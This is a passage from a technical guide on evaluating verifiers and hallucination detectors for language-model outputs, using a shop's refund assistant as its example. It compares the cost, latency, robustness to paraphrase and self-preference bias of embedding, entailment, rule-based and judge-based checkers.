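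The highest reported speed comes from small embedding models, with 435 million and 1.5 billion parameters, chosen to match the size of the models in the rival schemes. The highest reported accuracy on the GPT-3 biographies came from a model with more than 7 billion parameters, whose Pearson correlation was about 5 points higher than the smallest model's. A developer shouldn't expect both from the same setup.

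Sampling fewer answers may save more money than speeding up the comparison. With one of the large embedding models, the Spearman correlation on the biographies changed as follows:

| Samples | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 67.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.3 |

Using 8 samples instead of 20 cuts the sampling cost by 60% with no loss of accuracy on this test. The result might differ for other kinds of text, so developers should repeat the test on their own text before choosing a number of samples.

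### A worked example

Suppose that writing an answer costs 1 unit, an embedding 0.001, an entailment call 0.003 and a judge call 0.5. These prices are invented to show how the parts add up. The reply has 10 sentences. The stability-based schemes use k = 10 answers, including the reply the customer receives, so they need nine extra answers.

| Scheme | Evidence | Scoring | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
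| CheckEmbed | 9 answers: 9 | 10 embeddings: 0.01 | 9.01 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 9 answers: 9 | 90 entailment calls: 0.27 | 9.27 |
| Judge | Already available: 0 | 1 judge call: 0.5 | 0.50 |

CheckEmbed's scoring is 27 times cheaper than SelfCheckGPT's, but its total cost is only 3% lower because most of the cost of both methods comes from collecting evidence. OpenHalDet (Li et al.) also found that collecting evidence accounts for most of the cost of detection. The judge costs about one-eighteenth as much in total as either method.

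The order reverses if the system already samples ten answers for another reason, such as choosing the most common one. CheckEmbed then adds 0.01 units, SelfCheckGPT 0.27 and the judge 0.5.

Some designs also cost more than their descriptions suggest. G-Eval can sample a judge's score 20 times, which would cost 10 units here if the supplier charged full price for each sample. HaloCheck compares every sentence of every answer with every sentence of every other answer. By Besta and colleagues' formula, that takes k²s² = 10,000 entailment calls, or 30 units, so scoring costs more than sampling. Checking the 10 sentences directly against the refund policy takes 10 entailment calls, or 0.03 units. But if the generator first rewrites the reply so that each sentence stands alone, and the rewrite costs as much as an answer, the total is 1.03 units, about twice the price of the judge.

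The shop should compare these prices with the cost of mistakes. If one unit is one cent, CheckEmbed costs about $90 per 1,000 replies and the judge $5. If a wrong promise costs $20 and a staff review costs $3, each additional defective reply caught saves $17. To justify the extra $85, CheckEmbed would have to catch about five more defective replies per 1,000 than the judge without making more false rejections.

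### Measured latencies in Grounding Probes

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) timed two kinds of verifier on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The first, LettuceDetect, is a small model that marks unsupported words in a reply. The second uses an observer, a separate language model that reads the source, question and reply once without writing anything. A simple classifier then estimates from the observer's hidden states whether the reply contains unsupported statements. Unlike SAPLMA, this second method works with a rented generator, but its training took 15,090 labelled replies.

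The table shows the results on 2,700 RAGTruth replies:

| Verifier | Mean latency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 53 ms | 0.840 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 81 ms | 0.864 |
| Observer, 3 billion parameters | 60 ms | 0.879 |
| Observer, 7 billion | 119 ms | 0.884 |
| Observer, 14 billion | 198 ms | 0.894 |
| Large LettuceDetect and 3-billion observer | At least 81 ms | 0.915 |
| Large LettuceDetect and 14-billion observer | At least 198 ms | 0.924 |

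All of these times are far below the shop's three-second limit, so the shop could choose a verifier based on accuracy and price. The larger observer more than doubles the combined verifier's latency and adds only 0.009 to its AUROC.

The latencies for the combined verifiers are minimums because Rathmayr and colleagues calculated them from separate runs, taking the slower of the two times for each reply. When they ran both verifiers at once, on two A100s in one machine, the pair took 1.33 times the calculated latency. If the same ratio applies to the pair with the larger observer, that pair would take about 263 ms. Running the two one after the other takes 279 ms, so a second GPU would reduce latency by only about 6%. The comparison is rough because the ratio comes from a different machine.

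Latency also depends on the text. On a larger collection with many shorter inputs, the large LettuceDetect averaged 37 ms and the smallest observer 49 ms. On the RAGTruth replies, LettuceDetect was slower, averaging 81 ms to the observer's 60 ms. A developer choosing between two verifiers with similar latencies should time both on their own replies.

The same paper gives a latency of 131 ms for MiniCheck on a GTX 1080, a much older GPU, and 41 ms for a judge built on the 3-billion-parameter model, measured on a different A100. Rathmayr and colleagues mark both figures as not comparable with the rest. The judge and the observer each run the 3-billion-parameter model once, so the gap between the judge's 41 ms and the observer's 60 ms probably reflects the setup more than the method.

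### Cost tiers in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu sort detectors into three tiers by how much compute they need. Detectors in the lowest tier work from stored hidden states, and those in the middle tier need the language model loaded when they check a reply. The highest tier is SelfCheckGPT, which needs ten extra answers. The researchers used a server with eight L40S GPUs and a 70-billion-parameter generator.

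In the tier that needs the least compute, a version of the paper's DRIFT probe that uses only token probabilities took 2.1 ms per prompt, SAPLMA took 111 ms and the full DRIFT probe took 1.2 seconds. These "warm" times start with the hidden states already in memory. The paper adds 9.6 ms per prompt to extract them. That figure is almost exactly the 15.6-second loading time divided by the 1,634 prompts, and a table caption describes it as a disk load, so it probably measures reading saved hidden states, not running the 70-billion-parameter model to produce them.

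This omission matters little to a company that runs its own generator, because the hidden states already exist when the reply is finished. A company that checks text from another model has to run a model over each reply to get the hidden states, and this could easily take longer than running the probe.

Differences in software may also affect these times. SAPLMA's simple linear classifier takes 111 ms, while a similar classifier used by Rathmayr and colleagues takes less than half a millisecond once the observer has run. Their arithmetic is too similar to explain a gap of more than 200-fold.

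A method's tier depends partly on which computations are counted. Averaging token probabilities is in the middle tier, while the 2.1 ms probe, which also uses token probabilities, is in the tier that needs the least compute. In a live system, both could use probabilities that the generator has already computed.

The detector in *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the log probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each position, which the generator already produces as it writes. The only extra computation is running a network with 5 million parameters, about 30 times fewer than the base version of LettuceDetect. The paper gives no latencies because hardware, batch size and serving software can make such comparisons misleading. Parameter counts can also mislead, because HALT's network processes tokens one after another while LettuceDetect can process them in parallel, so latency may not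 fall in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Published latencies that are estimates

Hussain and Kantarcioglu say SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model. This appears to be an estimate, since their latency table has no measured time for SelfCheckGPT. They used ten extra answers, while Shapiro and colleagues count 20 for the same method.

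Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) estimate a much lower runtime of about 20 seconds for a sampling-based detector in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*. They assume five answers generated one after another, at four seconds each. Generating all five at the same time would reduce the latency to about four seconds, with the same total computation.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin argue that their scorer is up to 100,000 times faster than sampling, based on a sampling time of 20 seconds. They state that this time is an estimate, not a measurement on the same machine. Their scorer looks for unusually rare words and runs on an ordinary processor without a GPU. They measured it at 0.139 ms per passage when someone had already marked the names and numbers, and at 10.5 ms when software had to find them, which reduces the advantage to about 1,900-fold. The scorer is much less accurate, with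 an AUROC of about 0.58 compared with about 0.75 for sampling-based detectors in earlier papers.

### Batching

A GPU can often check several replies together in little more time than it needs for one, because much of the time is spent reading the model's parameters from memory. Suppose one reply takes 60 ms and a batch of 16 takes 200 ms. Batching then raises throughput from about 17 to 80 verdicts per second. But each reply now takes at least 200 ms, and the first to arrive also waits for the batch to fill.

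A busy service can fill a batch in a fraction of a second, but the shop sends one reply every 29 seconds on average, so it would need about seven minutes to collect a batch of 16. The shop should therefore check live replies one at a time and use batches for test questions and overnight checks. Some suppliers also charge less for requests that can wait several hours.

Low traffic also explains why hosting can make up most of the price. A GPU that takes 60 ms per verdict could return 1.4 million verdicts a day, but the shop needs only 3,000, so the GPU would be idle more than 99% of the time.

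### Tail latency

Tail latency is how long the slowest requests take. Developers usually describe it with a percentile. If the 99th percentile is eight seconds, 1% of verdicts take longer than that. An average can hide these slow verdicts. Suppose that of 1,000 verdicts, 950 take 0.8 seconds, 40 take 2.5 seconds and 10 take 8 seconds. The average is 0.94 seconds, well within the shop's limit, but 30 customers a day would wait too long.

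The shop therefore has to decide whether to send replies to staff or pass them unchecked when time runs out. Sending 10 late replies to staff costs $30. If 10% of late replies are defective, passing those 10 lets through one wrong promise on average, so review is cheaper if a wrong promise costs $50 but not if it costs $20. The shop should check whether late replies are defective more often than others, since long replies take longer to verify and contain more statements that could be wrong.

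Schemes that wait for several answers are more prone to long delays. If each of nine extra answers has a 5% chance of taking more than three seconds, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A developer can avoid most of this wait by scoring whichever answers arrive in time. The biography results suggest that losing one or two of ten samples lowers accuracy only slightly.

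Stopping early also does little to shorten the slowest verdicts. *VStress* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a scheme that makes up to five verifier calls and stops once further calls are unnecessary. In a test with malformed responses and timeouts, it averaged 4.39 calls, but the 95th percentile was still five. A scheme that decides after each verdict whether to continue also has to make its calls in sequence, so four calls may take longer than five made at once, even though they cost less.

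### Checking a sample of the traffic

A developer who only wants to know how often the assistant makes mistakes doesn't need to check every reply. If the shop uses the half-cent judge to check a random 400 of its 90,000 monthly replies, this costs $2 instead of $450. If 10% of replies are defective and the judge makes no errors, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Real verifiers do make errors, and the estimate has to allow for them. The first verifier from the earlier examples flags 70% of defective replies and 10% of sound ones, so it flags 16% of all replies when only 10% are defective. If the shop knows both rates from labelled replies, it can correct the result:

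defect rate = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (detection rate − false rejection rate)

This gives (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true rate. But the correction increases the margin of error to about 6 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the two rates.

With a fixed budget, a developer must also choose between checking more replies and checking each reply more often. Hu and colleagues compared three ways to spend about 5,120 verifier calls:

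| Policy | Items checked | Calls per item | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per item | 5,120 | 1 | 0.605 |
| Five calls per item | 1,024 | 5 | 0.638 |
| Adaptive | 1,497 | 3.42 on average | 0.654 |

Making five calls per item instead of one improves balanced accuracy by only 0.033 and covers a fifth as many items. Repeated calls to the same model help little because they tend to share the same errors. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, a verifier from a different model family added about seven times as much new information as a repeat call. The adaptive policy uses labelled examples to estimate how much new information each further verifier would add for its price. It beats five fixed calls on coverage and accuracy, but checks fewer than a third as many items as the one-call policy.

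Random sampling can't protect the customers whose replies it leaves out, so the shop has to check every reply that could contain a wrong promise. It could, however, use a cheap first check to decide which replies need an expensive second one.

### When a slow verifier is acceptable

Latency matters most when someone is waiting for the verdict. In a live chat, a shop has to hold back the whole reply until the check finishes, so customers can't watch the text appear as it is written. If the same assistant answers refund requests by email, a one-minute check would hardly matter. A team that ranks two models or tests an update overnight can accept even slower verdicts, as long as it can afford the total cost.

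Training needs high throughput, even though no customer is waiting. On one GPU, checking a million outputs would take 55 hours at 198 ms each, or 19 years at ten minutes each. Some training methods already sample several answers to each question, so a stability-based scheme could reuse those answers and only need to score them.

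## Robustness to paraphrase

The refund assistant can word one correct reply in hundreds of ways, but changing a single word can turn that reply into a false promise. A verifier therefore has to accept rewordings that keep the meaning, or it will produce false rejections. It also has to detect small edits that change the meaning, to avoid false acceptances.

These demands are in tension because the easiest way to accept more rewordings is to be less strict about wording in general. The CheckEmbed checklist tests only whether a scheme recognises the same meaning in different words, so a program that passed every output would meet it perfectly.

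### Why word overlap fails

Suppose the reference is "Ms Lee can return the headphones within 30 days for store credit." The table compares it with one correct rewording and three errors, using F1 on shared words:

| Output | Correct? | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit is available to Ms Lee if she sends the headphones back within 30 days. | Yes | 0.64 |
| Ms Lee **cannot** return the headphones within 30 days for store credit. | No | 0.92 |
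| Ms Lee can return the headphones within **60** days for store credit. | No | 0.92 |
| Ms **Kim** can return the headphones within 30 days for store credit. | No | 0.92 |

Each error keeps 11 of the 12 words, while the correct rewording keeps 9 and adds 7 new ones. Any threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts all three errors.

Word-overlap scoring can also reject a correct answer just because it is a full sentence. If the reference is "Paris" and the output is "The capital of France is Paris", the recall is 1 but the precision is 1/6, so the F1 is 0.29. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic marks with human ones on 450 answers to factual questions, each marked by four people. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

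| Automatic marking | Kappa with the four people |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Sentence embeddings, threshold 0.9 | 0 |
| Sentence embeddings, threshold 0.4 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Prompted judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Several earlier papers used it with the 0.5 threshold, which here agreed with people no better than chance. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 to 0.86). The questions each had a single short answer, so the judge's result may not carry over to longer texts.

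### What whole-answer embeddings miss

Embeddings were designed to handle rewording, but they can miss small changes of meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to embedding models learning to represent a word by the contexts it appears in, since opposites appear in similar contexts. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" therefore get similar embeddings. The same reasoning should apply to "30 days" and "60 days", or to two customers' names.

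In an example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models scored a negated version of the original sentence as closer to it than this paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

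The example is worse than average. Across the sentence pairs that people rated most similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. In nearly a quarter of cases, though, a scheme based on these scores would rank the negation above the paraphrase.

Longer texts make the problem harder, since one changed word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Two versions that differ only in "may" and "may very well" have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

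Some kinds of change are harder to detect than others. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negating a sentence caused embedding models to err in about 29% of cases, while making it less specific did so in about 10%.

### An embedding check that passed everything

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working system that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. The lowest score was 0.83, and a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

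The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so its balanced accuracy was 0.5. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test data, would have raised it only to 0.58.

Negated instructions had an AUROC of about 0.44 in both of Frias's collections, slightly worse than chance. Changed quantities and units were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.07, so the altered instructions nearly always looked safer than the faithful rewrites. Weakening "must" to "should" was about as hard to detect. This matters for the shop, because its policy depends on a number of days and on the word "only".

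A better embedding model can distinguish reversed instructions from paraphrases much more accurately. Frias also compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, and the best two of nine embedding setups reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. These embeddings therefore contain information about the change of meaning, but it is hard to use with a single threshold. The best threshold for lightly edited texts differed from the best one for heavily reworded texts by 0.11 to 0.56, and a deployed check has no label showing which kind of text it has received.

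Frias's collections are small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, and they come from a single project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. However, Cao's results on a much larger public dataset show the same trend.

### CheckEmbed's test with inserted errors

Besta and colleagues tested whether CheckEmbed detects small factual errors. For each of several legal articles, GPT-4o wrote one summary without errors and others with 1 to 10 deliberate mistakes. CheckEmbed gave the error-free summaries very high scores. Low scores became somewhat more common as the number of mistakes rose, but the difference was clear only with more than five. BERTScore and SelfCheckGPT showed similar trends.

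On scientific descriptions, a single mistake was enough to separate faulty texts from sound ones. Besta and colleagues present these results as plots, which don't show what share of faulty summaries a particular threshold would catch or how many sound ones it would reject.

Besta and colleagues also compared pairs of passages that look alike but differ in meaning with pairs that look different but mean the same, and CheckEmbed's scores for the two groups barely overlapped. This result looks more favourable and seems to conflict with Frias's audit, but they describe the meanings in the first group as "very different". A passage can differ that much only if many of its details change, whereas the refund assistant can mislead a customer with one wrong word. The inserted-error test is more relevant to the shop, and the result on legal summaries counts against CheckEmbed because a refund policy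 is closer to a legal text than to a scientific description.

### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that rule-based answer checkers, by contrast, fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Three of those studies show how often this happens and why.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers, most of them to mathematics problems, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so nobody has to label the results. Xin ran four checkers, two of which are the same software library, Math-Verify, set either to read LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, or to read plain expressions.

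| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-step checker (string, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 88.3% | Crashes (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

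Most of these failures have nothing to do with mathematics. For example, a checker accepts an expression but rejects it when a full stop is added. A developer could fix this with a line of code that strips the punctuation. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a published accuracy figure means little unless the paper also gives the checker's settings.

The ranking at the top is somewhat uncertain. Xin created 2,000 of the reference answers artificially, and without them the string normaliser drops from first place to second. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four test sets differ slightly. Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so a checker that accepts 53.8% of them may accept a much larger share of real correct answers.

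Rules can also accept wrong answers. The three-step checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more. This tolerance might be sensible for a measured length, but not for an invoice total or an order number.

### Rejections in real model output

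In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 model responses to mathematics problems, all of which a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and asked two language models to mark them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses to be correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found only one mistake. The checker most often rejected correct responses because of ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

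The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 answers, passes 774, all of them correct, and rejects 226, of which 87 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections (87/226) are mistakes, but it has rejected only 10% of the correct answers (87/861).

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on one model's answers. They measured precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts). On four sets of mathematics problems, precision was at least 0.99, and average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 across checkers. On general science questions, precision was still 0.98 to 1.00, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, which means one checker rejected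 65% of the correct answers.

Science answers are harder for rules because they come with units, names and explanations. But even in mathematics, a rule can fail to match the equal angles π/4 and 45°. Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms. A team that upgrades its generator may therefore mistake new false rejections for a drop in the generator's quality.

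High precision doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker might accept 810 of those and 8 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision would be 0.99, but it would still accept 8% of wrong answers.

### Trained verifiers and judges

A language model trained to compare answers can recognise many of the rewordings that rules miss. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify, using 50,000 answers that a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had marked correct. The trained verifier accepted 78.7% of these answers, while the rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%. For example, the rules rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although the two units are equivalent for work.

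This comparison favours the trained verifier in two ways. It had learned from Gemini's verdicts, and the test included only answers that Gemini accepted, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also included wrong answers. It tested several verifiers on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. One verifier was a reward model, which scores how good a response is, so its result depends on the score threshold. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

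| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: `math_reward` in verl, a training framework | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| Rules: `math_verify` in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.84 |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.69 |
| General-Reasoner's trained verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.72 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.73 |
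| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.75 |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.72 |

The trained verifier accepted more correct answers than the Math-Verify library but also about four times as many wrong ones. The `math_verify` module accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the trained verifier, so a trained verifier isn't always better than a rule-based checker, even on answers with awkward formats. The problems were chosen partly because rules tend to reject correct answers to them, so the rule-based checkers would probably do better on ordinary problems.

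Prompted judges tend to be too lenient. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, a lenient verifier accepted a third of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Superficial features can also lead judges to accept wrong answers. In another study in the synthesis, however, Tao and colleagues tested a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Whether a verifier is too lenient or too strict depends on its threshold and the answers, as well as its type.

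### A paired test

Since published rates vary so much, a developer should measure both kinds of error on their own outputs. A set of 200 short texts is enough for a first test:

1. Collect 100 correct outputs to different questions, ideally from the system that the verifier will check.
2. Write one rewrite of each that keeps the meaning. Make half of them light edits that change a word or two, and reword the other half completely.
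3. Write one altered version of each that changes the meaning with the smallest possible edit, such as a negation, a different number, a swapped name, or "must" in place of "may".
4. Have a person check all 200 by hand. "Within a month" is not quite the same as "within 30 days", and dropping "only" from "store credit only" may or may not change what the customer can do.
5. Run the verifier with the threshold it will have in use, and count crashes separately from rejections.
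6. Report the share of rewrites accepted and the share of altered texts accepted, with a breakdown by type of edit.

The light edits in step 2 are needed because people naturally write paraphrases with new words and reversals with almost the same words. When Frias tested embeddings on only these two kinds of text, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, which made the embeddings look worse than chance. The same embedding setups scored between 0.44 and 0.82 when wording and meaning were balanced. If a verifier accepts the light edits and rejects the altered texts, it is responding to meaning and not just to how many words have changed.

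A second person should write another set of rewrites before anyone relies on the result. Frias's check, which combined embedding similarity with word overlap, scored 0.750 on one collection but 0.533 on another from a separate writing session. An entailment model's AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533 between the same two collections. If a language model produces the rewrites, it should come from a different family than the judge, which may prefer familiar phrasing.

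The test should also include real mistakes. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding-based detection had an error rate of 0% on synthetic hallucinations, but 50% on biographies written by GPT-3 and 100% on ChatGPT's answers in HaluEval. The shop could add a few dozen faulty replies that its staff have already found.

### Why one average isn't enough

Suppose the paired test gives these results for three schemes:

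| Scheme | Rewrites accepted | Altered texts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.575 |
| Embedding similarity | 92 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.76 |
| Entailment model | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.76 |

The embedding scheme and the entailment model have the same average, but the embedding scheme accepted five times as many altered texts. Exact match has by far the lowest average, but it accepted no altered texts. A team that rewards a model in training might still prefer exact match, since false acceptances do the most harm in training, while a team that wants to find likely matches for a person to confirm would prefer the embedding scheme.

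Tao and colleagues' reward model shows the same thing with real data. Its balanced accuracy is almost the same at thresholds of 1 and 7, but it accepts more than twice as many wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

With only 100 texts of each kind, the rates are rough. If a scheme accepts 40 of 100 altered texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 50%, and a scheme that accepts none could have a true acceptance rate of almost 4%. The altered texts are also deliberately difficult. Most wrong replies in real traffic differ from a correct one by more than one word, so the embedding scheme would probably reject more than 60% of them.

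### Running a rule check first

A developer can combine a strict rule with a more flexible model. The rule checks every answer, and the model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. An answer passes if either accepts it.

Checking answers with a rule first and sending only the unmatched ones to a model judge works well if the rule's matches are nearly always right. The judge can accept correct answers that the rule missed because of unusual wording, and the developer doesn't pay to judge the answers that the rule matched. If a judge call costs half a cent and the rule matches 80% of answers, judging costs an average of a tenth of a cent per answer.

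However, the combination can't have fewer false acceptances than either part alone. In the invented example, exact match followed by the embedding scheme would accept at least 92 rewrites, but also 40 altered texts, which exact match rejects and the embedding scheme then accepts. Replacing the embedding scheme with a judge that accepts 90 rewrites and 5 altered texts would give at least 90 and exactly 5. The second-stage model therefore has to be strict. The rule does too, because the model doesn't check anything the rule accepts, such as an off-by-one answer that Xin's three-step checker passed.

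Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement with Math-Verify as the rule. The table shows precision and recall on the hardest of their four mathematics datasets, where Math-Verify alone had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877.

| Model | Model alone | Rule first, then model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained to verify | 0.948 / 0.721 | 0.954 / 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to verify | 0.979 / 0.880 | 0.971 / 0.904 |
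| General-Reasoner's trained verifier | 0.980 / 0.958 | 0.980 / 0.976 |

Every combination of rule and model recognised more correct answers than either alone, with slightly lower precision than the rule. These figures look better than the model's results on the answers that the rule rejected, which are the only ones the model decides. Of the rejected answers that the small untrained model accepted, only 52% were correct, compared with 86% for the trained verifier. A developer should therefore measure the model on the rule's rejections as well as measure the combination.

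Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this second position. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, but its false acceptance rate is unreported. Huang and colleagues' combination raised scores by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

The shop can use the same arrangement for the refund codes in its test questions. If the reference is "credit" and the assistant enters exactly that, the code passes. A judge looks only at entries that don't match exactly, such as "store credit" or "voucher". The free-text reply needs its own check against the policy every time, because the assistant can enter the right code and still promise a full refund in the reply.

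## Bias toward the generating model

The shop could rent its judge from the company that already supplies its generator. No new company would then receive customer data, but the judge might be the same model that wrote the reply, or a close relative of it. If such a judge favours the replies it checks, the cause could be any of the following:

- Deserved preference: the model wrote a better answer than its rivals, and the judge is right to say so.
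- Self-preference: the judge gives its own outputs more support than their quality earns. Family preference is the same extra support for other models from the judge's family, such as a smaller version of the same model.
- Shared error: the judge and the generator make the same mistake. If both count the 30 days from the order date and not the delivery date, the judge will pass a reply with the wrong deadline, whoever wrote it.

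Self-preference makes a judge generally lenient toward the assistant's replies, whatever they claim. The shop can offset this by making the judge stricter. Strictness won't correct a shared error, in which the assistant makes a false claim and the judge also treats it as true.

### Neutral schemes can still pass repeated mistakes

The CheckEmbed checklist asks only about bias toward the generator, and a stability-based scheme can do well on that question while passing many errors. Suppose 100 of the assistant's replies are defective. In 60 of them the assistant made a slip that it makes in only 20% of its answers to the same question. In the other 40 it misread the policy in a way that it repeats 95% of the time. SelfCheckGPT's risk score is roughly the share of new samples that don't support the sentence:

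| Sentence in the reply | Share of samples that agree | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip | 20% | 0.80 |
| Repeated misreading | 95% | 0.05 |
| Correct statement that the assistant usually makes | 95% | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the scheme flags nearly all of the slips and passes nearly all of the misreadings. The same sentence from another model would get the same score against these samples, so the scheme is not biased toward the assistant. But no threshold can separate the misreadings from the correct statements, and drawing more samples would only make the estimate of the 95% more precise.

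If a scheme scores replies by how well they agree with sampled replies, and all the samples come from model A, it will favour A, because A's replies will tend to agree with the samples more than model B's do. A team that uses the scheme to rank models therefore needs to compare each model's replies with samples from that same model.

### Why the obvious measure fails

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for other families mostly measures how good the family's answers are, rather than family preference.

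The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own outputs, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

An answer gets a support of 1 if the judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge picks the other answer in both orders, and 0.5 if the judge's choice changes with the order. The table gives the average support for each family and two measures of bias derived from it. The third column and the naive figures for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published averages.

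| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Its own judge's support for other families | Naive measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The naive measure compares one judge's support for different families. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased (0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160) and the Yi judge look fair (0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004). The corrected measure compares different judges' support for the same family, and gives both judges the same bias of 0.076 (0.620 − 0.544 and 0.497 − 0.421).

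A short derivation shows why. Each comparison shares out one unit of support between two answers, so every judge's average support across the four families is 0.5. The support that judge j gives family c is therefore

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how much better than average the whole panel rates family c, and γ_jc is what judge j adds to or takes from that rating. By definition, the b values sum to zero across families, and the γ values sum to zero for each judge and for each family.

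For a judge from family f, the naive measure subtracts the average of the other three families. Their b values sum to −b_f and their γ values to −γ_ff, so the result is

b_f + γ_ff + (b_f + γ_ff)/3 = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The corrected measure subtracts the average support that the other three judges give family f. That average also contains b_f in full, so it cancels:

b_f + γ_ff − (b_f − γ_ff/3) = (4/3)γ_ff

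γ is 0.057 for both Qwen and Yi, but b is 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi. Strong answers raised Qwen's naive score by 0.084, and weak answers lowered Yi's by 0.080.

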